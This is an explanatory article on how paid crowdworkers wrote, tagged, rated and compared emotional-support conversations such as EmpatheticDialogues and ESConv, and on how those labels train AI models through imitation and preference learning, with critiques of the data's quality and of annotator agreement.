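# Crowdworker annotation of the emotional-support dialogue data used to train AI models

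## Crowdworkers, labels and how a model learns from them

AI models learned to respond to people in distress partly from material that paid online workers produced. Workers without clinical training wrote conversations about personal difficulties, labelled the purpose of particular replies, scored replies and chose between them. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies of emotional-support dialogue systems published between 2020 and May 2024. It describes a shift from small neural networks built for a single task to general-purpose language models like the one behind ChatGPT. Many of the smaller networks learned from the crowdsourced collections EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv. Paid workers also contributed to the newer systems, chiefly by judging which of two replies was more helpful.

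Suppose someone types, "My mum has been in hospital for three weeks and tonight I shouted at my kids again. I'm failing everybody." A researcher collecting training data can give a worker four kinds of task based on this message. The worker can write a demonstration, which is a reply that a model will later imitate, such as "That sounds exhausting. Anyone would be short-tempered after three weeks of it." The worker can tag what a finished reply does, marking that one as reassurance and "What happened with the kids tonight?" as a question. The worker can rate a single reply, for instance from 1 to 5 for empathy. Or the worker can make a preference comparison, reading both replies and picking the better one by the standard given in the instructions. Tags, ratings and choices are all labels, meaning human judgments attached to text. A demonstration is also a label, because training treats it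 as the right answer to the message.

Annotation tasks often combine several kinds of label. For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), eight workers read 10,143 pairs of a distressed post and a reply. They looked for three ways of conveying empathy (reacting with emotion, interpreting the poster's feelings, exploring them further), graded each as absent, weak or strong, and highlighted the words that justified the grade.

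Writing is the hardest of the four to check. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) point out in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* that open-ended tasks have an enormous range of acceptable answers and that two workers rarely give the same one. Researchers can't check replies by counting how often two workers match, as they can with tags, because both may write decent but different replies to the woman who shouted at her children.

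### Who does the work

A crowdworker is a person who takes paid tasks, by the piece or by the hour, through an online platform. The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which advertised a "global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce" and charged per task. Kauffman (2026), a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had at one time signed up. Much of the work had moved to competitors such as Prolific by the time Amazon closed the platform on September 30, 2026. Upwork, a freelancing site, suits longer arrangements in which the researcher gets to know the workers. The researchers in the empathy study recruited eight people there and trained them through phone calls and feedback on sample posts.

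According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a researcher using Prolific builds the task on an outside website, supplies the link, and states how many workers to recruit and from which country. Prolific then calculates the hourly rate. Researchers usually add their own filters. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the researchers admitted only native English speakers in the United States or Britain who had some college education and an approval rating of at least 95% on past work. They also wrote test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly.

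Such filters remove many unreliable responses. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) reports a Mechanical Turk survey open only to workers with 500 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. The researchers still discarded 263 of the 1,100 respondents, 189 of whom had failed attention checks. But approval ratings reflect past requesters' satisfaction, and attention checks detect carelessness. Neither shows whether someone can comfort a stranger, so some emotional-support projects add training, as the ESConv project did with [a tutorial and an examination](#).

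Pay has varied widely. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), Hara, Adams and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. The average requester (the platform's term for a customer) paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work, and workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks and finishing ones that requesters then rejected. Recent academic projects tend to pay better. The Prolific workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* received $12 an hour, as did the 106 in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026). Conditions elsewhere remain poor. Of the platform workers surveyed for *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), 60% held a bachelor's or technical degree and 83% worked mainly out of financial necessity. On average,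 respondents earned about $59 a month from platforms for some 12 hours of work a week.

Requesters on Mechanical Turk could also refuse to pay for finished work and face no consequences, as Krista Pawloski, who started there in 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. This gives workers good reason to write what the instructions seem to call for, and to do it quickly. That pressure probably affects the supportive messages they write, though none of these studies measures the effect.

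### Why not clinicians?

Cost is an obvious reason to use crowdworkers rather than therapists. For *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese collection of empathetic medical conversations, workers received ¥50 per dialogue, roughly a third of a US dollar, and a researcher with a background in nursing research screened the submissions. By contrast, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) estimates a personnel cost of about €6,300 for having academics label just 41 research papers by hand. The tasks differ too much for a direct price comparison, but the gap explains why few projects could afford therapists for thousands of conversations. Preference learning needs even more data. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of thousands to millions of judgments, which many people must produce in parallel.

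Confidentiality keeps most records of real counselling out of researchers' reach. *Crowdsourcing in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2019) drew on conversations between users of a support service and a human listener, and describes users' reluctance to share them as a major bottleneck. Its dataset held more than fifty transcripts from 16 users, but only twelve, from four users, had usable emotional content. *Empath* (2026) had a larger source, 2,478 de-identified conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose trained volunteers answer texts under live professional supervision, but the sample dialogue it printed is simulated. Paid workers who converse for a dataset know that strangers will read the result, so researchers can publish it. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) therefore uses ESConv, a dataset of such conversations, as a public reference point, but warns that it is no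 substitute for private crisis-line data.

### From label to model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a vast body of general text and then fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a chosen dataset. Where that dataset consists of demonstrations, the usual method is imitation: adjust the model so that the replies people wrote become more probable. For a message *x* and a written reply *y* made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, with *T* the number of tokens, the objective is

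$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *θ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The inner sum runs over the tokens of one reply and the outer sum over all the demonstrations. If a worker wrote "That sounds exhausting", training raises the probability of "exhausting" after "That sounds" in reply to this kind of message. The probabilities must add up to one, so the alternatives together lose what "exhausting" gains.

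The training objective doesn't measure quality, so a thoughtful reply and a lazy one of the same length count equally if both pass the researcher's filters. As Chaudhari and colleagues note, this form of training uses only positive examples, so the model gets no direct evidence about which replies to avoid. The model can learn tags in the same way if a developer places the tag before the reply, so that the model learns to predict the tag and then the words.

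Preference learning starts from choices. Developers train a separate reward model, which takes a message and a reply and returns a single number, its score. To connect scores with choices they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]\right)}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *A*) is the score of reply *A* to message *x*, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B*. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when *A* leads by one point, and about 95% when it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

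When a reward model learns from comparisons, only the difference between its scores for the two replies matters. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a comparison doesn't show whether either reply was good. If both replies to the exhausted parent were poor, the worker still chooses the less poor one. Ratings avoid this problem, and a developer can fit a reward model to them directly by minimising the squared gap between its score and the worker's. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons for preferring comparisons. An absolute grade takes more effort and is more likely to be inconsistent, whereas in a comparison the second reply supplies a baseline. Ranking four replies also yields six pairs, whereas rating them yields four scores.

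Turning labels into scores removes most of the disagreement between workers. Suppose seven workers in ten prefer the reassuring reply to the question about the kids. The best-fitting difference in score is about 0.85 in favour of reassurance, regardless of who the other three were or why they disagreed. Chaudhari and colleagues note that such averaging can produce scores that match no individual's preferences. Losing the minority view may be serious in emotional support, because the three might be the people who wanted to talk.

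### Measuring agreement

Before they use labels, researchers usually check whether different workers give the same ones. Simple percentage agreement flatters the workers, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each category. Take two workers who grade the empathy of the same 100 replies (the figures are invented):

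| | B: none | B: weak | B: strong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: none | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| A: weak | 8 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| A: strong | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 18 + 14 replies, so *p*ₒ is 0.72. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.38. Kappa is therefore 0.34 / 0.62, about 0.55. Kappa falls further when one category dominates. If both workers call 90% of replies empathetic in a yes-or-no task, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

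Plain kappa treats a disagreement between "none" and "strong" as no worse than one between "none" and "weak". That is too harsh for a rating scale, so weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a one-step disagreement on this three-step scale earns half credit and a two-step disagreement earns none. Observed agreement rises to 0.84, chance agreement to 0.59, and kappa to 0.61. Quadratic weights give three-quarters credit for a one-step disagreement, which raises kappa to 0.67. A common convention calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, so the choice of weights alone moves these two workers' agreement from moderate to substantial. *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy* uses linear weights because quadratic ones tend to give higher values.

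Trained observers also find it hard to grade the quality of human contact. Mesa-Eguiagaray, Böhning and colleagues (2016), in *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, had pairs of trained research staff watch conversations between staff and patients on English hospital wards and rate each on a five-point scale, from warm and companionable to restrictive. The unweighted kappa was 0.55 over 354 interactions and ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 in single observation periods. A moderate kappa among crowdworkers therefore doesn't prove that they were careless.

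High agreement between workers does not prove that their labels are right. Workers who follow the same instructions can agree with one another and still depart from what a counsellor would say. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* reports that supporters in peer conversations often talk about their own experiences, a habit that professional counselling norms discourage. Imitation makes such replies more likely if workers write them, and the reward model scores them higher if workers prefer them. The only standard of good support in either formula comes from the researcher's instructions and the workers' own habits.

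Readers need to know what instructions the workers received and how they were prepared, but published papers often omit both. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that some training may have gone unreported. Researchers had released their guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks; for the rest, outside readers cannot consult the full instructions.

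## How EmpatheticDialogues was written and rated

EmpatheticDialogues contains about 25,000 short written conversations in which one person describes something that happened to them and another responds. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *I Know the Feeling* to train and test chatbots. The researchers, at Facebook's AI laboratory and the University of Washington, wanted a chatbot to notice the feelings that people imply in ordinary conversation, such as pride in a promotion, and to acknowledge them in its reply.

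Workers did the task in pairs. Each worker saw three emotion words from a list of 32, chose one, and described in one to three sentences a time when they had felt that way. Someone who chose "guilty" might have written about shouting at the children while their mother was in hospital. The pair then had two chats, one about each worker's situation. The worker who had described the situation was the speaker and opened the chat by talking about it, and the other was the listener, who replied. Each chat could run from four to eight messages. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description, so they had to work out from the speaker's messages what had happened and how the speaker felt.

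810 US workers on Mechanical Turk produced 24,850 conversations. On average, a description has 19.8 words, a conversation has 4.31 utterances and an utterance has 15.2 words. The listeners had instructions to be empathetic, but Rashkin and colleagues do not describe training them or testing whether they could respond empathetically.

A minority of the workers did most of the writing. The median worker took part in 8 conversations, while the mean was 61. With two participants per conversation, the workers filled about 49,700 places in total, and the less active half filled at most 3,240 of them, or under 7%. The collection therefore reflects the conversational habits of a few hundred people at most. Some of those habits may appear in both the training and test data. Rashkin and colleagues kept all conversations with the same speaker together when they split the data, so that topics would not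 overlap, but the same listener could still appear in both sets.

After the first rounds, the researchers also steered workers towards emotion words that had rarely been chosen. An even split would give each word 3.1% of the conversations, and the actual shares run from 1.9% for "faithful" to 5.2% for "surprised". This gives a model enough examples of the less common feelings, but it also means that the proportions don't measure how often people bring up loneliness or jealousy when they are free to choose.

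Quality control was light. Rashkin and colleagues read random samples of the most active workers' conversations, and after about 10,000 conversations had been collected, they limited those workers to 100 each. Some careless work got through. In one published example, the speaker says they love enchiladas, and the listener's only two replies are "nice" and "really?".

### What the listeners wrote

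In one conversation, a frightened speaker reports "strange noises around the house at night". The listener answers, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The speaker doesn't know, and adds that the uncertainty causes the anxiety. The listener says sorry and ends with "I wish I could help you figure it out". In two messages the listener names the feeling, asks a question and expresses sympathy, but doesn't suggest anything to do, such as checking the locks or ringing a neighbour.

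The happy counterpart begins with a speaker who "finally got promoted today at work". The listener replies only, "Congrats! That's great!" The speaker mentions having tried for a while, and the listener responds, "That is quite an accomplishment and you should be proud!" The speaker had picked "proud" from the list, and the listener used the word without having seen that choice.

Rashkin and colleagues also print ten conversations drawn at random from the training data. The listener asks at least one question in all ten, if "really?" counts. Most of the questions are about facts, such as what the brother studied, which breed of chicken, or how often the speaker plays the lottery. Stock phrases are also common. In conversations that began from the word "sad", listeners' most common words were "sorry", "oh" and "hear", all of which appear in "Oh, I'm sorry to hear that".

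Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, studied the listeners' replies more systematically. They randomly chose 20 conversations for each of eight of the 32 emotions (joyful, anticipating, trusting, surprised, angry, afraid, sad and disgusted). One person, whom they call an expert evaluator, labelled the purpose of every sentence the listeners wrote, considering what came before it. "Those symptoms are scary! Do you think it's Corona?" would count as two sentences, the first acknowledging and the second questioning. After merging similar labels, they had 521 sentences labelled with 15 intents.

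| Intent | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Questioning | 24.38% | "What are you looking forward to?" |
| Acknowledging | 22.46% | "That sounds like double good news." |
| Agreeing | 9.60% | "That's a great feeling, I agree!" |
| Consoling | 7.87% | "I hope he gets the help he needs." |
| Encouraging | 5.37% | "Hopefully you will catch those great deals!" |
| Sympathizing | 5.37% | "So sorry to hear that." |
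| Wishing | 4.41% | "Hey congratulations to you!" |
| Suggesting | 4.03% | "Maybe you two should go to the pet store" |
| Sharing own thoughts or opinion | 4.03% | "I would love to have a boy too" |
| Sharing or relating to own experience | 3.84% | "I had a friend who went through the same thing." |
| Advising | 2.69% | "Don't take too much money with you." |
| Expressing care or concern | 2.30% | "I hope the surgery went successfully" |
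| Expressing relief | 1.53% | "I am glad you were okay." |
| Disapproving | 1.15% | "But America is so great now!" |
| Appreciating | 0.95% | "It's nice to have a friend like you." |

Questions and acknowledgements make up almost half of the sentences, and suggestions and advice make up less than 7%. Welivita and Pu argue that questions show interest and keep the listener from jumping to conclusions, while acknowledgements let speakers feel they have a right to their feelings. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but nobody asked the speakers whether acknowledgements made them feel this way.

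The percentages are reported to two decimal places but are less exact than that. The rarest intents are each based on only five or six sentences, and there was only one evaluator, so there is no kappa or other measure of agreement. Some intents are also hard to tell apart. Welivita and Pu note that "I hope they find a vaccine soon" would count as encouraging after good news and as consoling after bad news, and a second evaluator might well have separated suggestions from advice differently. The sample also weights joyful and sad conversations equally, so the 5.37% figure for sympathy understates how often listeners offered it to someone who was sad.

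Welivita and Pu trained a classifier to label each sentence in the whole collection. Its 41 labels were the 32 emotions, the eight most frequent intents, and neutral, which covered the remaining intents. Since 521 sentences were too few to train on, they gathered more by searching for typical phrases, such as "sorry to hear" for sympathizing and "me too" for agreeing. The classifier chose the right label for 65.88% of the test sentences. Welivita and Pu report that the proportions across the collection resemble those in the hand-labelled sample, and they take this as validation of the taxonomy. This is weak support, because the classifier learned its categories partly from their own search phrases and so could not have revealed that a category was missing or badly defined.

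The classifier's output is more useful for showing the order of listeners' responses. Whatever the speaker's emotion, the first reply was most often a question or an acknowledgement, and agreement and suggestions became more common towards the end. About 77% of the conversations have four turns or fewer, which gives the listener at most two replies. Listeners also became more emotional as the chats went on. After hearing about a rotten cheeseburger from McDonald's, one of them wrote, "Oh gross, makes me never want McDonalds again". Welivita and Pu treat this as an example of personal distress, in which the listener takes on the speaker's emotion, but say they would need longer conversations to be sure of the pattern.

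### One question about empathy

In a separate task, 221 US workers on Mechanical Turk rated replies from several models that Rashkin and colleagues had trained to take the listener's part. Each worker saw at least one set of ten test examples, each with a reply from a different, randomly chosen source. Workers scored the replies one at a time for relevance, fluency and empathy, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). For relevance, they judged whether the reply was appropriate and on topic. For fluency, they judged whether they could understand it and whether the language seemed accurate. For empathy, they answered a single question, headed "Empathy/Sympathy", about how far the reply showed that its writer understood what the speaker was feeling. Every model received at least 100 ratings. In a second task, workers compared replies from two models and chose the better one, or answered "equal"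 or "neither".

Raters also scored the real listeners' replies in the same task, as a benchmark. These replies averaged 4.19 for empathy, 4.55 for relevance and 4.68 for fluency, so the raters thought they were good but weakest on empathy. The raters had not told the stories themselves, so the empathy scores reflect whether a reply seemed understanding to an outsider rather than whether the speaker felt understood.

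These scores were used to compare models, not to label the training data. Each conversation in EmpatheticDialogues has an emotion word and a description of the situation, both about the speaker, but no label for how empathetic the listener's replies are. A model that learns by imitation is therefore trained to reproduce both the reply of "nice" about the enchiladas and the congratulations on the promotion.

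In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, every row has a field called "selfeval" with a string of numbers such as 5|5|5_5|3|4, which repeats for each message in a conversation. Rashkin and colleagues do not describe this field. In *The meaning of 'self_eval'*, a user of the site, jonsnow12a, asked what it meant. Another user guessed that the speaker and the listener had each given scores, and a third pointed to an explanation by one of the dataset's creators but called it incomplete. Xu and Jiang (2024) write in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses* that participants rated each dialogue for empathy, relevance and fluency, which would fit the guess. Even if the guess is right, the scores apply to a whole conversation, so readers can't tell which of the listener's replies led to them.

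Xu and Jiang object that the dataset measures empathy along only one dimension. Their own scheme has four: whether the other person seems engaged, seems to understand, seems sympathetic and seems helpful. Two raters scored each of 1,833 customer-service conversations this way. Messages that expressed sympathy averaged 3.48 for perceived sympathy, against 3.04 for other messages, but the two groups hardly differed in helpfulness (3.87 and 3.86). The raters' overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.58 with helpfulness and 0.10 with sympathy. Customers with a billing problem want different things from people who are grieving, so these results don't apply directly to emotional support. They do show that raters can tell sympathy and help apart when they have a separate question for each, which the workers who rated the EmpatheticDialogues models did not have.

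The single question nevertheless became standard practice in the field. *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2024) quotes all three questions as the ones earlier studies used. It proposes more specific questions for each reply, such as whether the supporter is trying to explore the situation further, and adds one about whether the seeker's distress had eased by the end of the conversation.

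### Debnath and Conlan's critique

Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, question whether the dataset's dialogues are empathetic, though some of their objections are stronger than others.

Debnath and Conlan first question the list of emotions. Rashkin and colleagues say they merged the labels of several earlier datasets, but Debnath and Conlan could not find seven of the 32 words in the works cited for the list: anticipating, confident, prepared, sentimental, trusting, caring and faithful. They add that some of these, such as "prepared", are not what psychologists would normally call emotions. The complaint is partly unfair, because anticipation and trust are among the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, and Rashkin and colleagues cite Plutchik elsewhere in the paper. The other five do lack an obvious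 source. This matters more for training a model to recognise emotions from the labels than for the listeners' replies, since the word only prompted the speaker to think of a story.

Debnath and Conlan also say that nobody verified whether the stories fit the words. Rashkin and colleagues offer some evidence on this. They trained classifiers to guess the word from the story, and the best one was right 48% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing among the 32 words, so the words and stories are clearly related. It is harder to judge how closely, because some of the classifier's errors may be minor, such as answering "afraid" when the worker had chosen "terrified". The results also don't show whether a human reader would recognise the emotion.

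Another objection is that some descriptions gave away the feeling the listener was supposed to infer, but Rashkin and colleagues, who ran the task, say that neither worker could see the other's emotion word or description. Debnath and Conlan, who raise the objection, explicitly assume that both workers received the description before they chatted. They found that 1,015 of the 19,306 descriptions in the training data, about 5%, contain the exact emotion word, and that 2,192, or 11%, contain either that word or a close relative, such as "scared" for "afraid". They conclude that in those cases the workers in effect knew the label from the start. Rashkin and colleagues' account is more reliable on what the workers saw, because they ran the task.

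Speakers often opened the chat by repeating their description almost word for word, so any hints in it could still have reached the listener. But people do sometimes say outright that they are scared, and a listener who responds well to this has done nothing wrong. The hints also had little effect on the classifiers, whose best result fell only from 48% to 45% when Rashkin and colleagues removed the descriptions that contained the emotion word.

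The evidence for an imbalance between the two roles is stronger. Debnath and Conlan counted 18.8 tokens per utterance for speakers and 11.6 for listeners. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations from websites for learners of English, the two sides are almost equal, at 15.0 and 14.4. Welivita and Pu also counted the tokens in EmpatheticDialogues and found a smaller gap in the same direction, 17.88 against 13.69. Some difference is natural when one person has a story to tell, and a short reply can be kind. The imbalance still matters because models trained on EmpatheticDialogues usually take the listener's role, so they learn from the shorter and less developed half of each conversation, which typically has only two replies.

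The most serious objection is that nobody checked whether the conversations are empathetic. Welivita and Pu chose the dataset partly because "almost all the dialogues in this dataset are empathetic", but the only reason they give for this claim is that the workers were told to show empathy. Debnath and Conlan reply that no method exists for validating it. They propose the incidental empathy hypothesis, which holds that ordinary small-talk collections are just as empathetic as those researchers built for the purpose, because people naturally respond to each other's feelings when they chat.

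There is more evidence against this hypothesis than they acknowledge, although it is indirect. The real listeners' average of 4.19 is a limited check, since it came from other crowdworkers rating a sample. Rashkin and colleagues also tested a system trained only on Reddit conversations, which answered by selecting replies people had already written. Raters gave it 2.82 for empathy when it selected from Reddit comments and 3.45 when it selected from the EmpatheticDialogues listeners' replies. Part of the gain may come from a better match in subject, as the relevance score rose by a similar amount, and Reddit threads are not the friendly small talk that Debnath and Conlan have in mind. A proper test would have raters compare replies from EmpatheticDialogues and DailyDialog without knowing their source, and neither paper reports one. Experts have since re-rated some of the conversations, which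 gives a better indication of quality than the workers' instructions do.

Despite their objections, Debnath and Conlan conclude that EmpatheticDialogues contains some empathetic exchanges, but only of one type, in which a person looks back on a single incident with one unchanging emotion.

### Small talk and distress

Rashkin and colleagues describe the setting of EmpatheticDialogues as open-domain conversation, meaning talk about anything, and compare their data with other collections of chit-chat. They never presented it as a model of emotional support. The emotion words suit general conversation. About half of the conversations start from an unpleasant feeling such as anger, shame or loneliness, and the rest from words such as "excited", "nostalgic" and "content". The speakers recalled an experience because the task required one, not because they wanted the listener's help, and many had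 nothing they needed help with.

The ten random examples show how mild the material usually is. Seven start from pleasant or neutral emotion words, and their subjects include a puppy that has learned to sit and $100 won on a scratch card. Two of the other three are about brief frights, a bat on the porch and a brother who jumped out. Only one speaker has an unresolved problem. The rent is late, and the speaker is due to call the landlord, who "isnt very nice", the next day. The listener replies, "Oh no, I've been there done that too many times." This would pass as sympathy between friends. The speaker then says they don't want the landlord to make a big deal of it, and the conversation ends without another reply from the listener.

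## How ESConv was written, labelled and filtered

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, treat sympathy, such as the listener's reply about the late rent, as only one part of emotional support. A supporter should also find out what the problem is and help the person cope with it. To collect examples of all three, they paid crowdworkers to hold longer conversations in which a seeker described a problem and a supporter tried to help. The first version of the dataset, ESConv (Emotional Support Conversation), has 1,053 conversations. They average 22.6 minutes and 29.8 messages, about seven times as many messages as a conversation in EmpatheticDialogues. Supporters wrote longer messages than seekers (about 20 words against 16), whereas in EmpatheticDialogues the listeners wrote less than the speakers.

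### Hill's model without the insight stage

The workers' instructions came from a model of helping that the psychologist Clara Hill set out in a 2009 textbook. Hill divides a supportive conversation into exploration, insight and action. The helper gets the person to identify the problem during exploration, helps them understand themselves more deeply during insight, and helps them decide what to do during action. Helpers can change the order to suit the person. With the mother who shouted at her children, the helper might explore the problem by asking what happened that evening. For insight, the helper might suggest that she is holding herself to a standard nobody could meet with a parent in hospital. For action, she might decide to ask a relative to take the children for a night.

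Liu and colleagues kept exploration and action but replaced insight with comforting, which they define as "providing support through empathy and understanding". They argue that insight usually requires the helper to reinterpret someone's behaviour and feelings, which is difficult and risky for supporters without enough experience. They also left out some of Hill's individual skills, such as challenging, which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person hasn't noticed or doesn't want to change. A counsellor might challenge a statement like "I'm failing everybody". Liu and colleagues say such skills usually take professional experience and are too difficult for an average person.

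This was a sensible precaution, since a paid stranger who misjudges the situation will probably do less harm with a kind remark than with a wrong theory about why someone loses their temper. But comforting someone serves a different purpose from giving them insight, because it can leave their view of events unchanged.

The researchers took seven of Hill's remaining skills, which they called strategies, and added a category for everything else. The shares below are out of the 14,855 messages supporters wrote.

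| Strategy | What the message does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably with an open question | "Can you talk more about your feelings at that time?" | 20.9% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries or gives support of another kind | "I am glad to help you!" | 18.1% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | Affirms the seeker's strengths and encourages them | "You've done your best and I believe you will get it!" | 16.1% |
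| Providing Suggestions | Suggests a change without telling the seeker what to do | "Deep breaths can help people calm down." | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or feeling of the supporter's own | "I feel the same way!" | 9.4% |
| Reflection of Feelings | Describes what the seeker is feeling | "I understand how anxious you are." | 7.8% |
| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | "getting enough sleep before an exam can help students perform better" | 6.1% |
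| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Repeats what the seeker said more concisely | "It sounds that you feel like everyone is ignoring you." | 5.9% |

Suggestions and information together make up more than a fifth of the messages in ESConv. In Welivita and Pu's sample of EmpatheticDialogues, suggestions and advice made up less than 7% of the listeners' sentences. The first figure counts messages and the second counts sentences, but the gap is large enough to show that ESConv's supporters did more than sympathise.

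Supporters generally followed the order in the tutorial. They asked most of their questions early and made more suggestions once they knew the situation, and they used comforting strategies such as affirmation at a fairly constant rate throughout. But their exact sequences varied. The most common run of three strategies, a question followed by an affirmation and another question, made up only about 2% of all such runs.

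### From the tutorial to the closing survey

Applicants for the supporter's role first took a tutorial inspired by 7 Cups, a website where trained volunteers listen to people's problems. The tutorial had eleven parts, one for each stage and each strategy. Every part contained a conversation excerpt and a quiz question. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 (7.8%) passed.

The low pass rate suggests strict selection, and the tutorial probably removed many careless applicants, but the rate doesn't distinguish people who answered wrongly from people who gave up partway. The quiz also tested whether applicants had learned the definitions, and someone who can recognise a reflection of feelings in an excerpt may not be able to write a good one to a stranger in distress.

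Liu and colleagues also give 425 as the number of supporters in the finished dataset, or one for every two or three conversations. If that is right, everyone who passed wrote at least one conversation that survived the later filtering. That would be surprising, because the filtering removed more than half of the conversations, so 425 may instead be the number of people who qualified. There were 854 workers in total, including 532 seekers, which implies that about 100 people played both roles. Liu and colleagues say only that the hourly wage was reasonable.

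Only supporters took the tutorial. Seekers filled in a survey before the chat. In an example that Liu and colleagues adapted from the dataset, the seeker chose academic pressure from five problems and anxiety from seven emotions. They rated the anxiety's intensity at 5 on a five-point scale and wrote that their school had closed because of the pandemic. The supporter began the chat without knowing any of these answers.

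The survey also asked whether the experience was current or past, and in 75.2% of conversations it was current. The most common problem was ongoing depression, at 29.1%, followed by a job crisis (22.1%), a breakup (20.5%), problems with friends (15.1%) and academic pressure (13.2%). Workers chose the "ongoing depression" option themselves, so it doesn't mean they had a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues think COVID-19 may explain why depression and job crises were so common.

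Supporters had to choose a strategy before they wrote each message. In the example, the seeker opened by saying they were frustrated, and the supporter selected Question and asked why. The seeker explained that the school had closed without warning. The researchers encouraged workers to write a separate message for each strategy, so the supporter replied with two. In the first, under Affirmation and Reassurance, the supporter called the news "really upsetting and stressful". In the second, under Self-disclosure, they wrote, "I know I would have been really frustrated if that happened to me."

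After every two supporter messages, the seeker answered the question "Do those messages help you feel better?" with one to five stars. Later the supporter suggested talking to a parent or a close friend, and the seeker ended the chat by promising to take some action that week. In the closing survey, the seeker rated the intensity of the anxiety again, this time at 2. Seekers also reported how well the supporter had understood them and whether the messages had been relevant. The supporter rated how much detail the seeker had given.

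Half of the 6,213 star ratings in the dataset are fives, and only 4% are below three. The average rose from 4.03 in the first phase of a conversation to 4.30 in the second and 4.44 in the third. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the supporters had enough training. The ratings can't establish that, because there were no untrained supporters for comparison, and paid workers may rate other paid workers generously out of politeness. The wording also favours messages that soothe immediately. A useful early question may not make anyone feel better, which could be one reason the first phase scored lowest.

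### What the strategy tags record

Supporters chose a strategy before writing, so the tag records what they meant to do, which a later reader could only guess. But a supporter can choose one strategy and then write something else. In the school conversation, "I can see how that would make you frustrated" is tagged Restatement or Paraphrasing, although it describes a feeling.

*FiSMiness* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes two more examples. In one, a seeker hates their job but is scared to leave it. The supporter's reply, "I can feel your pain just by chatting with you", is tagged Reflection of Feelings but doesn't mention the fear. In the other, a supporter tells a seeker whose drinking has damaged their marriage, "I would do anything to save my marriage as you are doing". This reply has the same tag, though it is closer to self-disclosure.

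The tags are not arbitrary, despite these examples. Liu and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the eight strategies and found that each had characteristic phrases. "Do you" and "how" were typical of questions, "it sounds" of restatements, and "my" and "was" of self-disclosure.

The researchers also had newly qualified supporters review the tags on 2,545 messages from earlier conversations, 17.1% of the total. When more than 75% of the reviewers disagreed with a tag, the researchers checked it themselves. They changed 139 tags, about 5% of those reviewed and less than 1% of all tags. A tag that split the reviewers evenly stayed as it was. Liu and colleagues report no kappa for the strategies.

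A later relabelling suggests that the disagreements are more common than the 139 corrections imply. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to assign the same eight strategies to supporters in a larger release of ESConv, with 1,300 conversations. CoAI Group, the Tsinghua University group behind the dataset, gives the workers' own totals for that release in its online description, *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021).

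| Strategy | Workers' tags | Model's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Others | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Providing Suggestions | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Information | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 5.9% | 3.1% |

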